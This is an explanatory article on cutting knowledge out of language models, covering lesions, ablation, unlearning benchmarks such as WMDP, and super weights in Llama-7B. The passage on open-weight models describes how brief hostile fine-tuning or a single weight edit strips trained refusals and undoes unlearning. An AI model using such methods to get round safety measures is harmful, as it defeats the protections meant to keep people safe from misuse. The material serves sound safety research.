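# Removing knowledge from language models by deleting weights, and the discovery of super weights

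## What it means to cut knowledge out of a language model

A large language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training sets the values of its weights, the billions of numbers that store what the model learns from its training text, such as English grammar, the capital of Canada, the steps of a sorting algorithm, and the biology of viruses. There is no index of which weights store which facts, but researchers still try to remove chosen knowledge after training by setting some weights to zero or adjusting them. They then check whether that knowledge is gone and whether the rest of the model still works.

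People damage parts of a language model for two different reasons. Researchers do it to learn what a part does, and they restore the part afterwards. Developers who need to remove a skill or a body of knowledge want the damage to last. Both groups work with the same few components.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list that may contain thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. This vector, which the layers update as it passes through, is called the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the stream after a layer as the stream before it, plus the attention output, plus the feed-forward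 output. They leave out the rescaling steps that real models also need. Because each block only adds to the stream, disabling one removes its term from the sum, and the later layers compute from the altered total.

An attention block moves information between tokens. It consists of heads that run in parallel. In each head, one group of weights determines which earlier tokens to draw on, and another determines what to copy from them.

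The feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately. In the standard design it holds about two-thirds of the model's weights, according to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). The block consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its input weights with the residual stream to get a single number, its activation. The activation changes with every token, although the weights stay the same for every prompt. Each neuron also has a vector of output weights, which the block scales by the activation and adds to the stream. The output weights of all the neurons together form a matrix called the down projection. Many recent models add a gate, a further matrix whose result multiplies the activation, but the neuron still writes to the stream through the down projection.

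Geva and colleagues also found evidence that knowledge might sit in particular neurons. They took a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, sampled 160 neurons, and collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one pattern in the fragments for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. One neuron responded to military text ending in "base" or "bases", another to text about television shows. But deleting a neuron may not remove its topic, because the same study found that a layer's prediction combines the outputs of many neurons. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the word favoured by the layer as a whole was not the word favoured by any of its individual neurons.

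To illustrate the arithmetic of deletion, suppose the residual stream has only three entries, the layer has three neurons, and some input produces the activations below.

| Neuron | Activation | Output weights | What it adds to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | (1, 0, −1) | (2, 0, −2) |
| B | 0.5 | (4, 2, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| C | 1 | (0, 3, 1) | (0, 3, 1) |

The layer adds up the last column and writes (4, 4, −1). If we overwrite A's output weights with zeros, its activation is still 2, but 2 × (0, 0, 0) contributes nothing, and the layer writes (2, 4, 1). Holding A's activation at zero without changing the weights gives the same result, because 0 × (1, 0, −1) also contributes nothing. The two interventions give the same output for every input, so an experimenter can test a deletion without changing the weights.

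Zeroing one weight does much less. If we set only the 1 in A's output weights to 0, the layer writes (2, 4, −1), which differs from the original in one entry. In a real model with billions of weights, such a change normally has no noticeable effect, but some models contain "super weights", single weights whose removal makes the generated text incoherent.

Unlike the other way of silencing A, deleting its output weights lets the neuron keep detecting its pattern, because its input weights are still in place. The neuron no longer affects the rest of the model, but further training could give it new output weights.

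### Lesions, virtual lesions and pruning

The term "lesion" comes from neuroscience, where it means damage to a part of the brain. In the nineteenth century, the French physician Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains and observed what the animals could no longer do. *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* recounts that animals without a cerebellum lost coordination and balance. Flourens's instruments were too crude for precise cuts, and small lesions produced no specific deficits, so he concluded that mental functions are spread throughout the cerebrum. The size of his cuts had influenced his conclusion, which can also happen in lesion experiments on neural networks.

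Neuroscientists later found a way to do something similar to healthy volunteers. A magnetic coil held against the scalp induces a brief current in the brain tissue below and disrupts its activity. This is called a "virtual lesion" because the effect is temporary. *Transcranial brain stimulation* (Rothwell, 2018) describes a classic use. Scans had shown activity in the visual cortex of people blind from birth while they read Braille, but could not show whether the activity helped them read. Magnetic pulses to the visual areas disrupted the blind volunteers' reading but had no effect on sighted volunteers reading embossed Roman letters, so the visual cortex was helping the blind volunteers read.

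If a lesion of structure X impairs process Y, then damage to X is enough to cause the impairment. As *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* points out, this does not mean that only damage to X could cause it. If a model stops doing arithmetic after losing some neurons, then it needed those neurons in its present state, but other neurons may have been just as necessary.

In a language model, a virtual lesion means holding an activation at zero while the model runs. Once the interference stops, the model runs normally again. The more common term is ablation, which Zhang and colleagues define as replacing an internal quantity with zero or its average value and measuring how the output changes. Only replacement with zero has exactly the same effect as deleting a neuron's output weights, because replacement with the average leaves the neuron's usual contribution in the residual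 stream.

Lesions can also be partial. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) masks a random 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the weights in one component of one layer and leaves the rest unchanged. The study made 2,528 lesions in five model variants of about a billion weights each. Unlike a brain, a model can be copied exactly, so each new lesion can start from an undamaged copy.

The term "pruning" comes from engineering, where it means making a network smaller and cheaper to run by removing weights it can lose without a noticeable effect. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, distinguish this from unlearning because ordinary pruning does not target any particular knowledge. Pruning to remove an ability instead requires weights whose removal greatly harms performance on one kind of task and no other. Whether such weights exist is an empirical question.

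### Unlearning examples, facts and skills

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen data, knowledge or skills no longer affect it. Deleting weights is one method; most of the others train the model further. The field began with the narrower task of undoing the effect of particular training examples. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces it back more than two decades, to "decremental learning" for an older type of classifier. Interest grew after about 2016 with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, whose Article 17 lets people demand the erasure of their personal data. Researchers often read the article as also covering models trained on that data, but this is still debated.

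*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) sets an exact standard for unlearning a training example. Training on the example and then unlearning it must yield the same distribution of models as never having trained on it. The standard compares distributions because training involves chance and no two runs end with the same weights. Retraining from scratch without the example meets the standard by definition. Subtracting the example's effect does not work, because each training step depends on all the steps before it and nobody has an efficient way to calculate what one example contributed.

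Retraining takes a lot of computation, so Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The developer splits the data into shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' answers by vote. Each model trains on its shard one slice at a time, and the developer saves a copy of the weights before each slice. When someone asks for a deletion, the developer goes back to the last copy saved before the example was used and retrains that one model from there. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, this was 4.63 times faster than full retraining for eight deletions from a dataset of purchases, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, it was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, though starting from an already trained network reduced that loss to about two points. Lizzo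 and Heck judge such schemes rarely practical for large language models because the developer must plan for them before training starts and store far more data.

A model can retain knowledge even after the examples that contained it are perfectly forgotten. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data, retrain, and still get pictures that look like Spiderman, because the model generalises from the remaining data. A fact can survive in the same way when many documents state or imply it. Removing a fact is therefore a separate aim from removing examples, and the test is whether the model can still produce the fact, whatever its source. Copyright disputes involve both aims. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, claiming that they trained on its articles. A publisher in that position may object to the use of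 its text, to the text's reappearance in answers, or to both.

The last aim is to make a model lose a skill, such as writing programs in Perl or finding flaws in other people's software. Here there may be no list of documents to forget and no single answer to suppress. Roger (2024), in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, thinks the gap between facts and skills is smaller than it looks, because writing Python requires knowing Python's syntax, and one could remove that knowledge like any other. But Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, found that programming ability broke down differently from isolated facts. They had to run the edited model's programs to discover that it can keep producing plausible-looking code long after the code has stopped working.

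People want to remove skills from models mostly because they fear misuse. A model that can explain how to build a biological weapon or break into a power grid is dangerous if a malicious person uses it, and training it to refuse leaves the knowledge in the model. Removal also has limits, which Roger describes. It cannot stop a criminal from using the model's hacking knowledge without also taking that knowledge away from a student who wants to practise. It also cannot stop a capable model from working out the missing information again, or from using it when a user pastes it into the prompt.

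### Removal and suppression

When an edited model no longer gives an answer, the information has either been removed from the weights or suppressed, meaning it is still there but no longer shows in the output. Asking the model directly is not enough to distinguish removal from suppression.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, formally define removal. Suppose one model is trained in our world, where the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and another in a world where it was founded in 1949. A developer then applies the same unlearning method to both. If the method removes the fact, nobody can tell from the resulting weights which world a model came from, because the weights differ only in the random ways that training always produces. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the true answer, θ the weights after training,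 U the unlearning method, and I the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition covers only facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. It is also very strict, and the common methods that Deeb and Roger tested fell far short of it.

Others use "removal" and "suppression" somewhat differently. For Bogen and colleagues, removal concerns the influence of training data, and suppression concerns outputs. In the survey *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) sort methods by what their designers intend, and they classify locating and pruning the relevant weights as suppression. This can be right even though the weights are gone. In the toy layer above, deleting neuron A's output weights may close only one route by which the knowledge reached the output, leaving the rest of it intact in other neurons and layers. A separate test is needed to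 determine whether zeroing a weight removes the knowledge.

How much it matters whether knowledge is removed or only suppressed depends on who holds the model. If a company keeps the weights private, users can only send and receive text. The company can filter requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model, so *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) counts suppression as a defence against users who have only this access and ask in ordinary ways. Removal would still be safer, because a cleverly worded prompt can get past a refusal but can't recover knowledge the model no longer has.

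When a company releases open weights, which anyone can download, it loses all of those controls. Users can train the model further or edit it, and no one can recall the copies. Proud and Fram note that a small amount of further training, or a single edit to the weights, removes a model's trained refusals, because the underlying capabilities "stay in the parameters". *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that dozens of steps of hostile training have consistently been enough to undo current unlearning methods as well. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote an earlier explanation that further training usually adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that hardly change, which makes the wrapper easy to remove.

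Removing knowledge from an open-weight model also doesn't guarantee that people can't recover it. Someone with enough computing power can train a dangerous model from scratch, so Proud and Fram treat the goal as making recovery as difficult as possible. That difficulty depends on more than what the weights contain. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) points out that two models can hold equally little information about a harmful dataset, yet one can learn the material much faster than the other when trained further.

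### How researchers score a cut

Every experiment of this kind needs at least two scores: a forget score, measured on examples where the model should get worse (the forget set), and a retain score, measured on examples where it should do as well as before (the retain set). Neither score is enough alone, since a model that outputs gibberish has a perfect forget score. Many unlearning methods also build both goals into training. Ren and colleagues express this as minimising a forgetting loss plus λ times a retaining loss, where the developer picks λ to set how much the retaining loss counts.

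The most common measure of general damage is perplexity. To calculate it, the experimenter runs the model on ordinary text and records the probability it gave to each actual next token. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If three successive tokens got probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had chosen each time among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Some papers report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is the average loss in "nats". Proud and Fram, for example, allowed their edits of programming ability to raise the loss on general text by less than 0.05 nats, which is a rise in perplexity of about 5%. Perplexity readily reveals a broken model, but it is much less sensitive to the loss of a narrow subject, which affects few of the tokens in ordinary text.

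Researchers mostly test knowledge with multiple-choice questions. With four options, guessing gets about 25% right, so a model that has lost the knowledge should score about 25%, not zero. On 1,000 questions, a model that guesses will usually score within three points of that. A score well below 25% would be a bad sign, because a model has to distinguish the right answer in some way to avoid it so reliably.

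The standard set of questions on hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Specialists wrote four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of more than $200,000. The paper reports 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports 3,668 in the public release. The questions cover the precursors, neighbours and components of real weapons knowledge, because publishing the knowledge itself would defeat the purpose. To check that the public questions were a good proxy, Li and colleagues also tested models on 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish. The models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

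The same paper introduced an unlearning method called CUT, also known as RMU. It trains the model so that its activations change on hazardous text but stay close to their original values on ordinary text. Li and colleagues compared it with three earlier methods on Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights. The retain score came from MMLU, a broad exam in school and professional subjects that also gives four options per question. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

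| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| LLMU | 59.5 | 38.2 | 45.2 |
| SCRUB | 45.2 | 38.4 | 53.7 |
| SSD | 55.2 | 34.0 | 41.5 |
| CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |

Random guessing earns some points, so the losses are easier to interpret as shares of the model's margin above chance. The unmodified model scored 40.5 points above chance in biology, and CUT removed 36.2 of those points, or 89%. On MMLU, CUT removed 1.5 of 33.5 points, or 4%. LLMU removed 15% of the biology margin and 40% of the MMLU margin.

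An average score can still miss damage to knowledge close to the target. On MMLU, CUT left scores in college biology and college computer science largely intact but sharply reduced those in virology and computer security, the subjects nearest to what it was meant to remove. The virology and computer security sections include introductory material that a medical student or a network administrator would need.

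## Using lesions to find out what a part of the model does

In a lesion experiment, the experimenter replaces the normal output of one part of the model with a chosen value, then scores the model on the task that the part may serve. The part can be a single weight, a neuron, an attention head, a weight matrix or a whole layer. Some researchers also disable single entries of the residual stream, which they call units.

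A drop in the score means little by itself, because almost any damage makes a model somewhat worse. Testing the damaged model on other tasks shows whether the loss is specific to one task. Disabling several random sets of the same number of parts shows whether the loss depends on which parts were disabled or just on how many. Neuropsychologists put most trust in a double dissociation, in which damage to one region harms task X and spares task Y, while damage to another region does the reverse. With only the first result, X might simply be the harder task, which suffers first from any damage.

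### What to put in a part's place

Suppose a neuron has an activation of about 5 on nearly all text, and 7 on text about the military. Only the extra 2 carries information about the topic. Setting the activation to zero removes that information, but it also removes the 5 that later layers received on nearly every token during training. Losing that baseline may make the model worse at unrelated text, such as recipes.

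*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a neuron's activation with a constant can harm a model. It argues that any constant destroys the same information, but one far from the neuron's usual activation also adds noise to the residual stream, so the best constant is the one that does the least harm. Zero is often a good choice because most of the attention neurons it examined have activations centred on zero. Using the neuron's average activation corrects for those centred elsewhere, but it fails for a neuron that is at −3 half the time and at 3 the other half, because the average is zero, a value the neuron never has. The paper therefore proposes "peak ablation", which sorts a neuron's activations into narrow bins and uses the middle of the fullest bin as the constant.

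To compare the methods, they replaced randomly chosen attention neurons, 10% more at each step, until all were replaced. An attention neuron here is one entry of the vector that a head computes just before its output matrix. They also tried resampling, which fills in activations from a different input, here random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text. The table shows the percentage of tokens that two language models predicted correctly with half of these neurons replaced.

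| Replacement value | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 55.1 | 60.1 |
| Most common value (peak) | 44.5 | 51.3 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 |
| Resampled from unrelated input | 26.0–29.9 | 17.9–27.0 |

The peak value did the least harm in both models, but the difference from zero was only about three points, and in OPT the results for zero varied by nearly that much between random selections of neurons. In an image model, the peak, mean and zero values did about equally well. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words, zero did less harm than the peak value once 90% of the neurons were lesioned. No single value was best for all models. Someone who plans to delete weights should still test with zero, because it is the only value that matches a deletion.

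Resampling did so much damage because every replaced neuron passed on a signal about unrelated text. That signal can be useful if the other text closely matches the input. To find the neurons that make verbs agree with their subjects, an experimenter can run the model on "The keys on the table" and replace a neuron's activation with its value on "The key on the table". The neuron then has a natural value, and the only new information is that there is one key. But this method misses any neuron that has the same activation on both phrases, even if the model couldn't write a sentence without it.

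### Looking for a language network

Neuroscientists locate the brain's language areas by scanning people while they read sentences and lists of non-words, then marking the places that respond more to the sentences. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied the same test to 18 language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded the residual stream after every layer. They treated each entry in the stream at each layer as a unit, and ranked the units by how reliably they were more active on sentences. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per layer has 131,072 units, so the top 1% is about 1,300.

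They ran the lesions on ten models. After losing the top 1% of its units, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool", but it finished the sentence normally after losing a random 1%. On three sets of grammar and language-understanding tests, even a lesion of the top 0.125% had a large effect (a Cohen's d of 0.8, measured in standard deviations), compared with 0.1 for equally many random units. They averaged the random lesions over three draws per model. The random units matched the language units in number but not in typical activity, so part of the gap could come from removing larger values from the stream.

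The lesions show that the models needed these units for language, but not that the units serve only language. The units responded more to sentences than to equations or computer code, but every task reaches a language model as text. As AlKhamissi and colleagues point out, a model that can't process the question can't do the arithmetic either. By contrast, people with damage confined to the language areas of the brain can often still do arithmetic.

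The same approach gave mixed results for other abilities. To find units for demanding reasoning, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared activations on hard and easy arithmetic, disabled the top 1% of units, and gave the models 4,914 multiple-choice mathematics questions at five levels of difficulty. If the units served demanding reasoning, accuracy should have fallen more on harder questions, but this happened clearly in only three of the ten models. For social reasoning, they compared activations on ten stories about people with false beliefs and ten about outdated photographs or maps, and found specialised units in four models. The study used only one benchmark for each ability and no model with more than 13 billion weights, so the failures may be due as much to the limits of the search as to the models lacking such units. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026)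 adds that the study did not precisely test whether its findings hold when the format of the questions and answers changes.

### Separating grammar from reasoning

Larger models and a different search method gave a much clearer separation. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models of 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They built each task from pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each feed-forward neuron, they estimated how much swapping its activation between the two prompts would change the answer. They then took the top 0.1% for each task (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model) and swapped those neurons' activations while the model worked on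 a different task.

The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Neurons chosen on a task in | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant, but the other rows show double dissociations. Models with disrupted language neurons mostly still reasoned correctly but made grammatical mistakes, while those with disrupted physical-reasoning neurons wrote well-formed sentences but reached wrong conclusions.

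Two differences in method may explain why a language lesion spared reasoning here but broke everything in the earlier study. AlKhamissi and colleagues disabled units of the residual stream, which all later layers read, whereas Han and colleagues changed a small number of neurons that write to it. AlKhamissi and colleagues also chose their targets by activity alone, while Han and colleagues also estimated how much the answer depended on each neuron. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) found that a unit's activity in artificial networks is not a reliable sign of what it contributes to behaviour.

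Han and colleagues repeated the lesions in one 32-billion-weight model with other replacement values. Swapping the activations of the neurons for one formal-reasoning task lowered scores on the other formal-reasoning tasks by 32.9 points, while setting them to their means lowered scores by 8.0 and setting them to zero by 6.2. The contrast between domains remained, but the size of the loss depended heavily on the method, because a swapped activation pushes the model toward the wrong answer while a zero only removes the right signal. The 6.2-point loss is the relevant one for deleting a skill, and it is small. Lesioning more neurons increases the damage but makes it less selective. When Han and colleagues swapped 5% of the same model's neurons instead of 0.1%, the average loss within a domain rose from 18.3 to 43.0 points, and the loss in other domains rose from 2.0 to 16.6.

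### Artificial aphasias

Both of these studies began with an ability and looked for the parts of the model behind it. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* worked in the other direction, damaging each part in turn and recording the kinds of language errors that resulted. Aphasia is a loss of language through brain damage, and clinicians describe it by its symptoms, such as failing to find words or leaving out grammatical endings. The Text Aphasia Battery adapts a clinical examination for such symptoms to written answers, marking each of 21 symptoms as present or absent.

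Each lesion damaged one of seven kinds of weight matrix in a single layer of a billion-weight model. Four belong to attention. The query and key matrices select the tokens a head draws on, and the value and output matrices copy information from those tokens. The other three are the feed-forward block's up projection (the neurons' input weights), gate and down projection. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 112,426 outputs for symptoms. Earlier work had checked Gemini's scores against those of human experts on 561 texts.

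Damage to feed-forward matrices produced at least one symptom in 59.4% of outputs, and damage to attention matrices did so in 56.8%. The kinds of symptoms differed somewhat more. Feed-forward damage tended to produce vague content, stock phrases, very short sentences and answers that went off topic. Attention damage more often disrupted fluency and word forms, with false starts and garbled spellings. Among the feed-forward matrices, damage to the down projection caused the most symptoms overall, and damage to the gate often left only punctuation or a repeated function word. These are only tendencies, since feed-forward lesions raised the rate of unclear meaning, the symptom that shifted most, by just 2.2 percentage points over the average for all lesions.

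The symptoms also depended on where the lesion was. Missing grammatical endings and function words were most common after lesions in the earliest layers, while false starts and sound-like errors peaked about 60% of the way through the model. Lesions beyond about 70% had almost no effect. Larger models were harder to impair. In a model with seven billion weights, destroying a component in a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, and the difference between attention and feed-forward blocks reappeared only when the researchers damaged several layers at once.

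For comparison, the researchers scored 6,000 human texts, 5,000 from people with aphasia and 1,000 from people without it. Meaning was unclear in 45.2% of the human texts and 14.4% of the model outputs. Word-finding trouble appeared in 22.2% of the human texts and 0.3% of the model outputs. Repetition loops appeared in 10.9% of the human texts and 43.4% of the model outputs. Part of that difference comes from the experimental setup, because always generating the most probable next token encourages loops.

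Human symptoms also come in groups, so clinicians can speak of types of aphasia. Experts scored a smaller sample, in which 50 of 306 human texts fitted the pattern of a classical type and none of the 255 model texts did. Earlier studies reported that lesions in language models reproduce human types of aphasia. The new results are compatible with some resemblance, particularly if one searches for it, but the overall patterns differ. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the circuits behind different simulated impairments overlap heavily. A model's matrices therefore don't correspond to the brain areas whose damage causes similar symptoms.

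### When one lesion hides another

The experiments so far compared the damaged model with an intact one and credited the difference to the damaged part. This works if each part contributes independently of the others. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, tested that assumption in a network small enough to take apart completely. It had 19 neurons and 51 connections, and an evolutionary algorithm had shaped it to play the arcade game Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and about 1,650 for a human player.

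The researchers first removed every neuron and every connection, one at a time. Removing neuron 0 together with all 11 of its connections made no real difference to the score. But removing only one of those connections, a loop from neuron 0 back to itself, did more damage than any other single lesion.

The wiring explains this. Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". An input neuron, labelled −4, pushes its activation up, and the loop holds it down so that other actions can be selected. Without the loop, the network mostly does nothing and gets shot. If the input from −4 is removed too, the loop is no longer needed to hold the activation down.

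| Input from −4 to neuron 0 | Loop on neuron 0 | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Normal |
| Removed | Intact | Normal |
| Intact | Removed | Poor |
| Removed | Removed | Normal |

Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical lesion effect. They first saw it in cats, in which a second brain lesion partly or fully restored behaviour that an earlier lesion had disturbed.

To credit parts fairly, Fakhar and Hilgetag used the Shapley value, which game theorists devised for dividing a joint payoff among the members of a group. Start with every part disabled and restore them one by one in some order. When part *i* comes back, record how much the score changes, and then average that change over all possible orders:

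γᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

Here n is the number of parts, R is one of the n! orders, S_R is the set of parts restored before *i* in that order, and v is the score when only the given parts work.

The average also accounts for parts that can substitute for one another. Suppose a network scores 1 if neuron A or neuron B works, and 0 if neither does. Removing either neuron alone doesn't change the score, so single lesions make both look useless. In the Shapley calculation, A adds 1 if it is restored before B and 0 if it is restored after. Averaging the two orders gives A a value of 1/2, and B gets the same.

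In the Space Invaders network, neuron 0 had seemed irrelevant, but the Shapley calculation ranked it as the most important neuron and traced its importance to the loop. The connection from −4 got a negative value because the network played better on average without it, which single lesions had not shown. The ranking from single lesions was misleading, although it had seemed to have independent support because the lesions that most disturbed the network's overall pattern of activity also reduced the score most. The Shapley values showed no such relation to the disturbance.

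Nobody can calculate this exactly for a large model. Even 51 connections can be combined in more than two quadrillion ways, so Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated their values from about 70,000 sampled combinations of lesions. Language models show signs of the same problem, which is that a single lesion may have no effect because another part can substitute for the damaged one. Mistral 7B still predicted 48% of tokens correctly with half its attention neurons set to zero, compared with 60% when intact, so many of those neurons must have been replaceable.

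### From a lesion to a conclusion

If a lesion harms a task and random lesions of the same size do not, the model in its present state needs the lesioned part for that task. *Lost in translation*, an article on causal reasoning in neuroscience, explains why this doesn't make the part *the* cause. Suppose a model can produce "Ottawa" through neurons A and B together, or through C and D together. A is necessary for the first route but can't complete it alone, and the model doesn't need that route if the other one works. Deleting A may therefore change nothing, or it may lower the score because C and D are a weaker substitute. Either way, the experimenter has not found a single place where the model stores the capital of Canada.

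*Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* warns that disturbing one brain region may force the brain into a state that never occurs naturally, and advises caution before calling a single region necessary or sufficient for anything. Comparing replacement values raises the same concern about language models. If setting a neuron's output to zero has an effect but setting it to its mean does not, the model may have needed only the neuron's usual constant output, and not anything the neuron detects.

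Even a real and specific effect doesn't show what a part does. Fakhar and Hilgetag describe an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording disabled every transistor of a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and checked which video games would still start. Disabling some transistors stopped only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations that the game happens to depend on; they don't store the game. Jonas and Kording called the results "grossly misleading". Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore recommend using single lesions together with other methods to test a specific hypothesis, not to map which part does what.

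A part of the model may hold a copy of the knowledge even if a lesion there has no effect, because the model may not have been using that copy. A large effect doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone either, since the lesion may only have suppressed it. In the Space Invaders network, the loop on neuron 0 was the most damaging connection to lose, but all it did was suppress the "no action" output.

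## How a single weight can disable a language model

The lesions in the previous section mostly disabled hundreds or thousands of parts at a time, and the models often kept many of their abilities. But Llama-7B, an open model from Meta with about seven billion weights, can't write a sensible sentence if one particular weight is set to zero. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) identified this weight and similar ones in eight other models by tracing a few enormous activations back to their source. Engineers had first encountered unusually large activations while trying to make models smaller.

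### Outlier features

Models normally use 16 or 32 bits for each weight and activation. Quantization saves memory by rounding these numbers to a coarser scale that needs fewer bits. A simple 8-bit method uses 127 equal steps on either side of zero. The largest number in the group sets the size of the step, so a single extreme value can make ordinary values round to zero. If the largest number is 2, the steps are about 0.016 apart and 0.2 stays almost the same. If the largest is 60, the steps are about 0.47 apart and 0.2 becomes zero.

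In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found that some entries in large language models' token vectors reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and on at least 6% of the tokens. They called these entries outlier features. In a model with 6.7 billion weights, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six entries.

As models grew from 6 to 6.7 billion weights, the share of layers with outliers jumped from 65% to 100%, and the share of affected tokens from 35% to 75%. The increase was smooth when Dettmers and colleagues plotted the outliers against perplexity instead of size, so outliers seem to depend on how well a model predicts text and not just on its size.

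Setting the outlier features, at most seven entries, to zero increased perplexity by 600–1,000%, whereas setting seven random entries to zero increased it by 0.1%. The quantization method LLM.int8() therefore keeps the outlier features in 16 bits and rounds everything else to 8.

### Massive activations

An outlier feature is an entry that is large on many tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a rarer case, where a single activation on a single token is far larger than the activations around it. They call an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median in the same layer. In Llama 2 7B, the largest reached 2,622, while the median was 0.2. A short sentence produced about 40,000 activations in a layer's output, and at most four were massive.

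Each model's massive activations always appear in the same places. In Llama 2 7B they are in entries 1415 and 2533 of the residual stream, on the first token of the text and on the first full stop or line break. In Llama 2 13B they appear only on the first token. Mistral 7B also has them on other punctuation and on words with little meaning, such as "of". In the two Llama 2 models, none of the entries with massive activations met Dettmers and colleagues' definition of an outlier feature.

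The values also hardly depend on the text. Over 100 long texts, the largest activation in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. To test whether the model needs these massive activations, Sun, Chen and colleagues changed them in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run normally. The table shows perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and average accuracy on five question-answering tests.

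| Massive activations | Llama 2 7B: perplexity | Llama 2 7B: accuracy (%) | Llama 2 13B: perplexity | Llama 2 13B: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95 | 4.88 | 71.94 |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75 | 5,729 | 37.50 |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94 | 4.88 | 71.92 |

Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did no harm. The models evidently depend on the massive activations, but only as constants. Sun, Chen and colleagues therefore compare them to a bias, the constant that many neural networks add to a layer's output regardless of the input.

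### Tracing the spike to one weight

Sun, Chen and colleagues did not explain where the massive activations come from. Yu and colleagues noticed that they first appear right after the down projection of an early layer. They write this projection as

Yᵢⱼ = Σₖ Xᵢₖ Wⱼₖ

Here Xᵢₖ is the activation of neuron k on token i, Wⱼₖ is the weight from that neuron to entry j of the residual stream, and Yᵢⱼ is the total that the block adds to entry j for that token. W has one row per entry of the residual stream and one column per neuron. In Llama-7B, each Yᵢⱼ is a sum of 11,008 terms, one per neuron.

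Yu and colleagues found that when this sum is large, a single term usually accounts for most of it, because one neuron has both an extreme activation and an unusually large weight into that entry. The sum is then approximately Xᵢₖ Wⱼₖ for that neuron. They call the weight a super weight and the resulting massive activation a super activation.

This makes the weight easy to find:

1. Run the model once on any prompt. For every layer, record the activation with the largest magnitude going into the down projection and the one with the largest magnitude coming out.
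2. Plot both against the layer number and look for a layer where both have a spike. In Llama-7B this is layer 2, counting from zero.
3. Check which neuron the input spike belongs to. It is neuron 7003, which gives the column.
4. Check which entry of the residual stream the output spike is in. It is entry 3968, which gives the row.
5. Set the weight in row 3968, column 7003 to zero and run the model again. If a large spike remains, repeat the search.

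A caption in the paper swaps "row" and "column", but the equation and the published coordinates use the order given here.

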